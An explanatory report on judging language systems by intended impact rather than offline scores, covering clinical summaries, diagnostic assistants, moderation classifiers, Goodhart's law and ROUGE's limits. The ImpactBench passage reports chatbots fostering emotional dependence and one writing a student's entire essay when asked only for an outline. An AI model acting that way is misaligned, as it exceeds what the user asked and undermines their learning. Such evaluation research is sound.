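# Evaluating language systems by their intended impact: summarisation, clinical decision support and content moderation

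## From output to outcome: what scores measure and what they leave out

A language system is a program that produces or classifies text. Hospitals use such systems to summarise patient records and suggest diagnoses, and social media platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. Developers usually judge a system by an *offline score*, which they get by running it on stored test cases and comparing its outputs with answers that people prepared in advance. The organisations that deploy the system care instead about its *intended impact*, the change they want it to make in the world. A hospital wants doctors to make better decisions in less time, and a platform wants fewer people to see abuse. A *proxy metric* is any measure that stands in for the intended impact because it is cheaper or faster to obtain.

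### The chain from output to outcome

Four steps connect a system to its intended impact. The system produces an *output*, such as a summary or a label on a post. A person or another program uses the output to make a *decision*. The decision leads to an *action*, such as prescribing a drug or deleting a post. The *outcome* is what happens to the people concerned, such as recovery or exposure to abuse. Offline scores nearly always measure only the output, and a good output can still fail to improve any of the later steps.

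High ratings from physicians can make summaries of hospital records look successful even when the summaries don't measurably improve speed or accuracy. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had a large language model (LLM) summarise the notes of patients with heart failure. Eight physicians then answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between the record alone and the record with a summary. They rated 93.1% of the summaries very or somewhat useful, and seven of the eight expected to save time. They took 9.45 minutes on average with a summary and 10.30 without one, a difference that could be due to chance, and their answers were about as accurate either way.

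The reader's decision also depends on things outside the text. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of the customer reviews and the reviews themselves. Chance decided which came first. The summaries moved opinions more when people read them before the reviews than after. A score computed from a summary's text would be the same in both positions. (The purchases were imaginary favours for a friend, so the experiment measured stated intentions and not sales.)

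In medicine, a model can be far more accurate on its own than the people who use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three LLMs, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to work through the scenarios with one of the models or with whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the control group. The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms, and that many users then did not include the right suggestion in their final answer. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the exact figures have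 probably changed. But neither exam-style questions on the same conditions nor simulated patients predicted how people fared with the models.

Classifiers for content moderation, the programs that sort posts, are usually scored on how often they agree with human reviewers about which posts break the rules. This score does not measure how quickly posts are removed. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) followed public Facebook posts by news providers and modelled how much engagement (likes, shares, comments) the removed posts would otherwise have collected. It estimated that removal prevented only 24–30% of that engagement. The median post gathered half of its engagement within three hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), so even an accurate label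 comes too late to prevent most of the engagement if it is applied the next day. The estimate covers everything Facebook removed from these pages, most of it spam, so it measures the whole moderation process rather than one classifier.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, gathered 28 cases of this gap from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and sorted them by cause. In some, developers had relied on a measure that did not track what users needed (*proxy displacement*). In others, they had mistaken performance at the time of testing for lasting ability (*temporal collapse*) or reported an average that hid failures among particular groups (*distributional concealment*). One case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm that missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation. The cases don't show how common such failures are, but they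 do show that the failures occur in more than one field.

### Intrinsic, task-based and impact evaluation

*Intrinsic evaluation* assesses the text or label itself. The score may come from a formula such as ROUGE (which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary), a human rater, or an *LLM judge* (a model that grades another system's output). The physicians who called the summaries useful were judging text, so their ratings were intrinsic too. *Task-based* (or extrinsic) evaluation measures how well people perform a set task with the output, outside real use. The timed chart reviews and the medical scenarios were both task-based.

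*Impact evaluation* measures what changes when an organisation deploys a system, usually against a comparison group. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2025) defines impact as a change in key performance indicators, the quantities that the system's users already care about. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate, from the second-order effects that follow when people use it.

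A test task can look almost identical to daily work. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) used 57 mock consultations to test software that drafts a doctor's consultation notes. Five clinicians listened to each recording and were timed as they corrected five notes on it. They weren't told that models had written four of the notes and the consulting doctor had written the other. Correcting a generated note took 136 seconds on average, compared with 96 seconds for a doctor's note.

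Moramarco later timed a finished system with real patients, in a doctoral thesis that Reiter summarises. Over seven months, 20 clinicians edited generated notes during or just after their appointments. They spent 9% less time on this than they had spent writing notes before the system arrived, and the edited notes had slightly fewer mistakes. Reiter thinks the saving may be too small to repay the cost of the tool. The mock study could show which errors added to editing time, but not whether a clinic should buy the software, because nobody in the study was writing notes from scratch in the middle of a working day, which is the clinic's alternative.

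### The basic statistics

Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, of which 50 break its rules, and a classifier flags 60 posts, 40 of them correctly. Its *precision* is the share of flagged posts that really break the rules: 40/60, or 67%. Its *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that it finds: 40/50, or 80%. (The sepsis alarm had a recall of 33%.) *F1* combines precision and recall in one number:

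F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 / 1.467 ≈ 0.73

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall, 5% precision and an F1 of just under 0.10. Accuracy is less informative here because the classifier in the example gets 97% of posts right, but one that flagged nothing would get 95%.

These measures count posts, but exposure depends on views. If the 40 posts the classifier caught would have drawn 100 views each, and the ten it missed drew 10,000 each, its recall is 80% by posts but under 4% by views. Attention was also concentrated in the Facebook study, where the top 1% of American English posts drew 58% of the engagement, Northeastern University reports.

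*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relation. Spearman's version compares ranks. If a metric ranks four notes 1, 2, 3, 4 and their editing times rank 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. In the mock consultations, Moramarco and colleagues found that editing time had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the number of errors and omissions, and of 0.41 with the length of the note. The 0.41 is a useful minimum for a metric, because one that correlates less closely with editing time is a worse guide to it than the number of sentences in the note.

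Correlation does not establish cause. Verma and colleagues found that physicians finished faster when they answered more of the questions from the summary (a correlation of −0.62). But the physicians chose how much to use it, and they may have used it most when the patient's history was simple. The *treatment effect* is the difference in a measure between having the system and not having it. A physician cannot see the same patient for the first time both with and without a summary, so researchers compare groups. *Randomisation* assigns people to the groups by chance, which makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody recorded. If a hospital instead gives new software to its most enthusiastic doctors, it may mistake the effect of their enthusiasm for the effect of the software.

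The comparison also has to fit the question. Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's utility as a person's capability after using it minus a reference level. The reference can be the person's earlier capability, which suits questions about learning, or unassisted capability at the same moment, which suits questions about help on the job.

A *95% confidence interval* indicates how precise an estimated effect is. It is a range computed so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In the chart-review study, the estimated effect was 0.85 minutes saved. With roughly 30 reviews in each condition and standard deviations (a measure of spread) between 3.5 and 4 minutes, the interval is about 0.85 ± 1.9, or from 2.8 minutes saved to 1.1 minutes lost. This calculation is rough because it treats the reviews as independent, although each physician did several.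 Still, it shows that the study was too small to tell whether the summaries were useful.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often report an *odds ratio*. If treatment fails for 10 of 100 patients with a system and for 20 of 100 without it, the odds of failure are 10/90 and 20/80, and their ratio is 0.44. The risk has halved, so the odds ratio overstates the change in risk, as it does unless the event is rare. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13, entirely above 1. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenya, reported an adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because that interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a benefit, and the data are consistent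 with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

### How rarely researchers measure impact

Test-set scores were not always the norm. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, traces how evaluation changed in natural language generation, the branch of natural language processing (NLP) that deals with producing text. None of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 conference tested a hypothesis with numbers; authors argued from linguistics or engineering. By 2000 researchers were trying metrics, human ratings and task-based studies side by side. By 2010 shared tasks, in which many teams submit systems to the same test, had standardised the methods, and the wider NLP field expected ROUGE scores in any paper on summarisation. By 2020 evaluation had become a research topic itself. Then LLMs began to write as well as the people who had supplied the reference texts, sometimes better, so comparing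 their output with those texts made less sense. Researchers turned to LLM judges and to experts who mark specific errors. Impact evaluation has little place in this history, but Reiter hopes it will be much more common by 2036.

Reiter's 2025 paper estimates how rare impact evaluation is in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP research. The archive held 105,850 papers on 12 March 2025, too many to read, so Reiter started with the 122 papers in the Industry Track of one large conference, EMNLP 2024. Reiter read every abstract, opened the paper wherever the abstract hinted at an impact evaluation, and found ten papers that contained one. The best keywords for finding such papers, "deployed" and "A/B test" (a comparison in which different users get different versions), matched only six of the ten. Reiter then searched titles and abstracts across the whole Anthology for those keywords and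 three similar phrases. The search returned 537 papers, of which 41 gave figures on the impact of a deployed system. Adding the four Industry Track papers that the keywords had missed brings the count to 45, or 0.04% of the Anthology.

Reiter's best estimate is higher, 0.1%, because the search misses papers. Its recall on the ten known cases was 60%, and dividing 41 by 0.6 gives about 68 papers, or 0.06%. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 26% to 88%, which implies a total of 47 to 156 papers (0.04% to 0.15%). Reiter's own range is 0.05% to 0.2%. The keywords came from industry papers and may well be less effective on the rest of the archive, which is a reason to favour the upper end.

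Even the 45 papers that included an impact study mostly described it in little detail. Only 14 gave it at least half a page and a table or figure. One of the Industry Track papers, on matching postal addresses, described its offline scores in detail but gave only a few sentences to an 8.79% fall in delivery defects.

The 0.1% figure should be read with care, because the archive includes theory and linguistics, where nobody would expect an impact evaluation, and excludes the medical journals that publish trials of language systems. The share was 8% in the Industry Track, which is a fairer test. Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives Of EdTech*, reviewed 204 papers on language technology for education and found that 9.8% reported real deployment, which is only a precondition for measuring impact. Searching medical venues does not necessarily turn up impact evaluations either.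 Reiter, in *More on evaluating impact*, cites a review of NLP in cancer care that included these venues and found none.

Impact evaluations are hard to carry out because they take time and money and often need a partner who can deploy the system, which may be why 32 of the 45 papers appeared in Industry Tracks. People at several companies told Reiter that they run such studies but have to keep them confidential. Companies are especially reluctant to publish bad results, so the published studies probably make the systems look better than they are. Many NLP researchers have also never learned how to evaluate impact, and their field developed around common test sets, which allow every system to be tested on the same cases. Impact studies lack this uniformity because deployed systems have different users.

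Much research is not meant to guide deployment, and Reiter does not ask for impact data in theoretical papers or work in progress. Gaudeau and colleagues likewise write that non-deployment "is not itself a failing", since methods and datasets may legitimately come first. They object that authors who present an undeployed system rarely discuss how it might reach a classroom. Test sets are also useful within research. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reports the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt's argument that benchmarks rank models reliably. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image test sets, the models' ranking held even though their accuracy figures changed. The same paper adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

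Impact trials are difficult to run as quickly as developers change their systems. In a comment on *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (Reiter, 2023), a reader pointed out that rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing and can change how an LLM behaves, while a proper trial is expensive, so most changes will only ever be checked with a score. Reiter replied that nobody knows whether the scores predict real-world benefit. Medicine also relies on cheap early measures, but it has enough trials to test them against, whereas NLP has too few impact studies to do this.

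## Stating the intended impact before choosing a measure

Evaluators can check whether a score predicts the intended impact only after that impact has been written down. Many developers skip this step. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or study text-generation systems and surveyed 61. In the survey, 26% had no plans to deploy their system, and 77% evaluated it partly to report results in a paper. Some interviewees confused the quality they wanted with the metric they used for it. One, when asked about a project's key criteria, answered that the system's perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) matched the best published figure. Most respondents were researchers, so product teams may do better.

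### Writing the target down

A target statement specifies the people whose situation should change, the decision that should bring about the change, the outcome, the deadline, the comparison, and the harms that would count against success. Here is one for each of three systems.

| | Hospital record summary | Diagnostic assistant | Hate-speech filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose situation should change?** | Newly admitted patients with long records | Patients at a primary care clinic | People who are targets of abuse |
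| **Which decision carries the change?** | What the admitting doctor prescribes | The clinician's diagnosis and treatment plan | Whether the platform removes a post, and how soon |
| **Which outcome?** | Fewer patients harmed by a drug that their record warns against | Fewer patients whose treatment fails | Fewer occasions on which they see abuse |
| **By when?** | Discharge from hospital | 14 days after the visit | The first three months of use |
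| **Compared with what?** | Doctors who have only the record | Clinicians without the assistant | User reports and human review alone |
| **Which harms count against success?** | Other errors caused by facts missing from the summary | Harm from wrong advice; needless tests and drugs | Removal of permitted posts |

The diagnostic column follows the Kenyan trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The paper describes the best primary outcome as an open question, because deaths and hospital admissions are too rare to compare without far more patients.

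If nobody can name a decision that a summary would change, there is no reason to expect it to improve patients' health. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) recommends writing a *theory of change*, which lists the expected outputs, outcomes and impacts along with the assumptions that connect them. To find possible harms, it suggests a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people assume that the project has failed and propose reasons why.

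Evaluators should choose the comparison with the same care. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) points out that the alternative to an AI product may be a human teacher, a simpler chatbot or a paper form, rather than nothing. Evaluators should also record how people work before they start using the system, since this is hard to reconstruct later.

Even careful evaluators can measure something other than the impact they set out to achieve. The UK guidance describes a fictional evaluation of a tool that summarises documents for civil servants who brief ministers. The tool's theory of change ends with the quality of decisions, but the evaluators measure only the time spent on each briefing note and the quality of the notes. Staff take 3 hours 15 minutes per note with the tool and 4 hours 55 minutes without it. Experts rate the notes almost equally (80%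 and 81%), and the department extends the roll-out. That may be sensible at an early stage, but nobody has checked whether ministers make better decisions.

### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after, meaning a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or safety. GSM8K, for example, is a set of school mathematics problems intended to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. A high score is good evidence of skill at school mathematics, but weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general.

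*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the creators of language-model benchmarks support such claims. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out unsuitable papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions lacked wide agreement. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and that figure is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested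 their design captured users' intentions better. The counts are also approximate, since two reviewers who independently assessed 46 of the papers reached only moderate agreement (a *kappa* of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

Benchmarks with the same label may measure different things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same quality should rank models in a similar order, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. A platform should therefore not choose a model for its hate-speech filter based on a benchmark's name. Weak agreement does not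 prove that a benchmark is invalid, however, since a word like "safety" may cover several separate qualities.

### Goodhart's law and business indicators

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, because they can improve the number without improving what it stands for. Reiter warns that researchers who optimise test-set scores run into this problem, but argues that impact evaluation avoids it by directly measuring the key performance indicators (KPIs) that people care about.

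A key performance indicator (KPI) measures impact well when it is the intended outcome. In a trial of computer-written letters about giving up smoking, Reiter and others asked people after six months whether they had stopped, and tested their saliva for nicotine. In some of Reiter's other examples, the KPI may not be the intended outcome. The developers of a system that alerts credit officers to news about borrowers reported that 23% of its alerts contained new information, which does not show that any officer made a better decision. An online shop that compared two translation systems measured pages per visit and purchases, which are the shop's goals and not necessarily the shopper's. Zhou and colleagues found that practitioners often measure clicks and accepted suggestions once a system is in use. The Center for Global Development warns that students can use a tutoring app heavily without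 learning.

A KPI such as time saved can improve while patients do worse. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, and the records of 100 contain a warning that should change what the doctor prescribes. Without a summary, doctors spend 12 minutes reading each patient's record and miss 10 of the warnings. With a summary, they spend 7 minutes per patient. The summaries include 85 of the warnings and doctors find 3 more by opening the full record, so they miss 12. The hospital has saved 83 hours and asks the developer to save more. The next version produces shorter summaries, which cut the time to 4 minutes per patient but include only 75 of the warnings. Doctors find 5 more in the full record. The hospital has now saved 133 hours, but its doctors miss 20 warnings, twice as many as they did without a summary.

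All of these figures would come from real use, but a hospital that chose the version that saved the most time would pick the worst one for patients. Goodhart's law therefore applies to impact evaluation whenever the KPI is a proxy. The remedy is to measure the intended outcome, or at least count likely harms alongside the KPI. Moramarco did this in the study of consultation notes by counting mistakes as well as measuring editing time.

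Another weakness of counting removals or rejections is that the counts include wrong ones. The UK guidance describes a fictional fraud detector for grant applications. The evaluators want to know how many rejections are correct but can see only the total, so they also track successful appeals. Officers using the detector reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of a similar number. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the guidance presents this as a sign that officers using the detector did not reject more legitimate applications.

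That does not follow. If appeals overturn 4% of rejections in each group, the number of people who win an appeal rises from 40 to 80. People who were eligible but never appealed are missing from both figures. A platform that judges its filter by removals and successful appeals would have the same problem.

### Whose impact counts

People affected by the same system can want different things from it. If an assistant saves a clinician an hour a day, the hospital may want the clinician to see more patients, the clinician may want to go home on time, and patients may want longer appointments. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) recommends users' productivity as one measure of benefit, but notes that higher productivity can also have bad effects. A study that measures only time saved does not show who benefited.

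On a social media platform, the company wants users and advertisers to stay, speakers want their permitted posts left up, and targets of abuse want to take part without seeing it. Suppose a stricter filter removes 80 more abusive posts a day and 40 more permitted ones. Better data could correct those numbers, but deciding whether the change is worthwhile also requires judging how bad it is to leave up an abusive post compared with removing a permitted one. The groups also overlap. Someone who quotes an insult to complain about it is both a target of abuse and a speaker whose post the filter may remove.

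If nobody decides whose interests count, the interests that count tend to be those of whoever supplies the data. One practitioner told Zhou and colleagues that user feedback came disproportionately from business customers. Patients produce no usage data in a doctor's software, and people driven off a platform by abuse stop producing it there. A target statement should therefore record who chose the outcome and whom they consulted, and include at least one outcome or harm for each group with a conflicting interest. Evaluators also need enough people from each important group to estimate the effect on that group, as the UK guidance advises.

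### Reporting several outcomes

Jin and colleagues propose a formula for the overall impact of a technology. For each aspect of life that it affects, they multiply the scale of use by the impact, and then add up the results:

I(t) = Σ scale(t) × impact(t)

The formula is meant as a framework for thinking, but it shows how a single total can hide harm. Suppose one filter scores +6 for reducing abuse and −4 for removing permitted posts, while another scores +2 and 0. Both total 2, although only the first harms speakers. In discussing how to combine moral judgements, Jin and colleagues mention a rule that avoids this problem by rejecting anything completely unacceptable on any one criterion.

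An evaluator can apply the same idea by reporting each outcome separately, with its own confidence interval, and setting limits on harm in advance. A platform might decide to keep a filter only if the people targeted see less abuse and wrongful removals rise by no more than one per 10,000 posts. The evaluator should also name one primary outcome before the study begins. If a system has no effect and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

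The platform must still decide whether to keep the filter, which involves weighing the outcomes against each other. Reporting the outcomes separately lets people who would weigh them differently see what trade-off they are accepting.

### Scoring human impact by benchmark

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to bring human impact into benchmarks. Their *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* assembled 809 tests from 26 benchmarks. Each test concerns either a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, or a harmful one, such as fostering emotional dependence. One model played a teenage or adult user who tried to make a chatbot fail within six turns, and another model judged the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in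 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student asked for a thesis and an outline, and the chatbot went on to write the entire essay.

ImpactBench covers behaviour that accuracy scores ignore, since a model can behave harmfully while producing an excellent essay. It also detects failures that emerge only after several turns, and developers can rerun it on every new model. Results are available by topic, which is useful because the overall ranking depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna avoided harmful behaviour more often than Claude Sonnet 5 when every conversation counted equally (66.3% and 63.6%), but slightly less often when every benchmark counted equally (58.5% and 59.3%).

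The judgements are fairly reliable but open to dispute. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases (a kappa of 0.67). On the four tests that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten chatbots and came second.

Even a perfect judge would rate only the chatbot's behaviour, because no real user took part. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that passing a test of support for users' agency does not show that anyone becomes more independent. The rating would be the same whether a student copied the essay and learned nothing or studied it and wrote a better one next time. Simulated users can also mislead, as the simulated patients did in the UK experiment with medical scenarios. The failure rates also do not show how often chatbots cause harm in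 ordinary use, because the simulated users were pushing them to fail.

Researchers could check whether the ratings predict learning by randomly assigning students to chatbots with high or low ratings for supporting learning, then testing the students weeks later without any chatbot. If students with the higher-rated chatbots learned more, and the result held across several pairs of chatbots, developers would have grounds for using the rating as a proxy for learning.

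## Why ROUGE and similar scores part from what readers decide

ROUGE has been a standard proxy metric for summarisation since Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004. A summary scores higher the more words it shares with a human-written *reference*, but a high score does not guarantee that readers will make good decisions.

### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Let R be the number of words (or pairs) in the reference, S the number in the summary, and M the number that match. Recall is M/R, precision is M/S, and their F1 simplifies to:

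ROUGE-1 F1 or ROUGE-2 F1 = 2M / (R + S)

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that series has L words, and R and S again count single words, then:

ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (R + S)

Suppose a patient about to have surgery takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. The reference summary is "Stop warfarin before surgery on Monday". Summary A, "Do not stop warfarin before surgery on Monday", contains all six words of the reference and two more. Summary B, "Withhold the anticoagulant ahead of the operation on Monday", has nine words and shares only "on" and "Monday" with the reference.

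| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summary A** | 12/14 = 0.86 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| **Summary B** | 4/15 = 0.27 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

Summary A scores about three times as high as summary B, but a doctor who followed A could send the patient into surgery at high risk of bleeding. Summary B gives the right instruction.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the problem is that ROUGE matches wording rather than meaning, so "stop" and "withhold" count as unrelated. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, list several extensions of ROUGE that add synonyms, none of which replaced the original. A later metric, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of words, which are similar for words with similar meanings. That should raise summary B's score, but A still contains every word of the reference. BERTScore is also affected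 by changes of style. When Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, had an LLM lengthen or shorten summaries of scientific papers without changing the content, both ROUGE and BERTScore shifted by 5% or more.

ROUGE also gives every word the same weight, regardless of what would happen if a reader acted on it. "Please also stop warfarin before surgery on Monday" scores 0.86, the same as the dangerous summary. The penalty is tiny in longer texts, where adding "not" to a perfect 100-word summary lowers ROUGE-1 only from 1 to 0.995. When Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand, they found factual errors in 60. The models that produced them dated from 2017 and 2018, but ROUGE is no better at detecting such errors today.

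A single reference summary also has to serve every use of a document, even though people disagree about what matters in it. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. On average, an article had 5.4 sentences that at least one person marked, but only 0.6 that three or more marked. When the summary had to answer three given questions, the second figure rose to 1.4. Adding references did not help across 13 systems, where ROUGE-1's correlations with human ratings of relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence were only 0.06 to 0.08 with one reference and 0.03 to 0.05 with ten.

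References may be worse than the summaries they are supposed to test. The most widely used set, CNN/DailyMail, takes its references from the highlights that news sites print with their articles, and some contain stray links to other stories. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of earlier models trained for the task, although GPT-3 had much lower ROUGE scores. A careful expert's summary is a better standard than these highlights. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025), which deals with explaining scientific papers, human-written summaries got the highest ratings.

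What a summary should contain also depends on what its reader already knows. Aries, Zegour and Hidouci (2019), in *Automatic text summarization*, distinguish background summaries, for readers new to a subject, from update summaries, which leave out what earlier documents have covered. A family doctor who has prescribed warfarin to a patient for ten years needs to know only that the hospital has changed the dose, while a doctor who has never met the patient needs the history too. If the reference summary includes the history and the dose change, ROUGE will give the longer summary a higher score for either doctor.

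### One metric, three tasks

ROUGE can still be a good guide for some purposes. In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) tested ROUGE on three tasks with news articles. Readers answered factual questions, chose topic tags, or judged how similar two articles were on a four-point scale. Each task used 100 articles or pairs of articles in ten versions: the full text, a human-written summary, and summaries from eight systems. Six of the systems were neural models, including BART, T5 and GPT-3, and two copied sentences from the article. Pu and colleagues kept the summaries to a similar length so that no system could gain by writing more.

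The readers were graduate students with good English as a second language. Ten of them did the tagging and similarity judgements, and answered questions that the researchers had written from the reference summaries. Another ten answered questions written from the full articles. No reader saw two versions of the same article, and each saw the same number of texts from every system.

Summaries cut readers' time by about 60% for answering questions and tagging, and by 42% for judging similarity. Readers chose tags and judged similarity about as well with summaries as with the full text, but they answered questions much less well. On the questions written from the articles, the F1 between their answers and the correct ones fell from 0.68 with the full text to 0.33 with a summary.

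Pu and colleagues then calculated how closely the systems' average ROUGE-1 scores matched their readers' average performance. The intervals below are rough because calculating them requires treating the eight systems as a random sample.

| What readers did | Correlation with ROUGE-1 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions written from the reference (F1) | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.00 |
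| Answered questions written from the article (F1) | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.98 |
| Chose topic tags (accuracy) | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| Judged similarity (rank correlation with the correct scores) | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The 0.98 correlation is partly circular. ROUGE measures how much of the reference a summary repeats, and the questions tested readers on facts that the researchers took from that same reference. The marking was also based on shared words. Readers of the full article scored only 0.51 on these questions, compared with 0.75 for readers of the reference, although the article contained more information. Some of their answers were correct according to the article but counted as wrong because they did not appear in the reference. On questions written from the article, readers of the full text scored 0.68 and readers of the reference scored 0.37. ROUGE-1 still had a correlation of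 0.91 with performance on those questions, so circularity cannot be the whole explanation.

Eight systems are too few to show that ROUGE is useless for predicting tagging or similarity, since both intervals include strong correlations. They are even too few to show clearly that ROUGE predicts answers to the article-based questions better than it predicts tagging. Tagging accuracy also varied only from 87.7% to 90.4% between systems, so there was very little difference for any metric to predict. These correlations are for averages over 100 texts. They were much lower for individual summaries, so a metric that ranks systems correctly may not help find a bad summary in a patient's file.

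The study shows that the best summary depends on the task. GPT-3's summaries were general, with few names and numbers. Among the nine kinds of summary, including the human-written one, they ranked second for tagging and second to last for answering questions. A metric that gives each summary a single score could not rank GPT-3 correctly for both tasks. Metrics therefore have to be validated for each task, and a strong correlation with answers to news questions is no evidence that ROUGE can identify which summaries of patient records prevent prescribing errors.

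### Using a decision as the test

Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, did without references altogether. Their system, DecSum, summarises a restaurant's first ten reviews on the website Yelp to help people predict its average rating after 50. They first trained a model, f, to predict the later rating from the full text of the reviews, X. DecSum then chooses a set of sentences, X̃, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

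α × log|f(X̃) − f(X)| + β × log W + γ × D

The first term is small when the model makes the same prediction from the summary as from the full text, a property that Hsu and Tan call *decision faithfulness*. W measures how much the mix of good and bad signs in the chosen sentences differs from the mix in all the reviews, which helps keep a complaint in the summary when most reviews are favourable. D measures repetition. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the three terms.

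Hsu and Tan chose 200 pairs of restaurants whose average ratings were equal after ten reviews but at least one star apart after 50. Online workers read summaries of both restaurants and guessed which would end up rated higher, with three guesses per pair for each type of summary. They were right 54.7% of the time with DecSum and 49.7% with PreSumm, a summariser trained on news, even though DecSum's text was less grammatical and coherent. DecSum's result was better than chance (p = 0.017). Its five-point lead over PreSumm is less certain, because with 600 guesses per method the 95% interval is roughly −1 to 11 points.

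Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, used trading decisions to test digests of the Taiwanese stock market. Morning briefs summarised the previous day, and closing-bell reports analysed the day just ended. Each digest came in three versions. One was a transcript of journalists on a financial news channel. GPT-4o wrote the other two, one from news about the stocks with the most striking trading figures ("performance" in the table) and one from news about the companies the journalists had mentioned ("insight").

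Three LLMs and three experienced investors then chose stocks to buy or sell, using only the digest. A purchase was correct if the price rose by more than 0.55% by that day's close (after a morning brief) or the next day's opening (after a closing report). A sale was correct if the price fell by more than 0.50%. The table gives the percentage of correct trades.

| Investor | Morning: journalist | Morning: performance | Morning: insight | Closing: journalist | Closing: performance | Closing: insight |
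|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.9 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 55.6 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.9 | 47.0 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 54.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.5 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
| Person A | 39.6 | 43.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| Person B | 36.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 53.5 |
| Person C | 34.4 | 49.3 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 75.0 | 54.2 |

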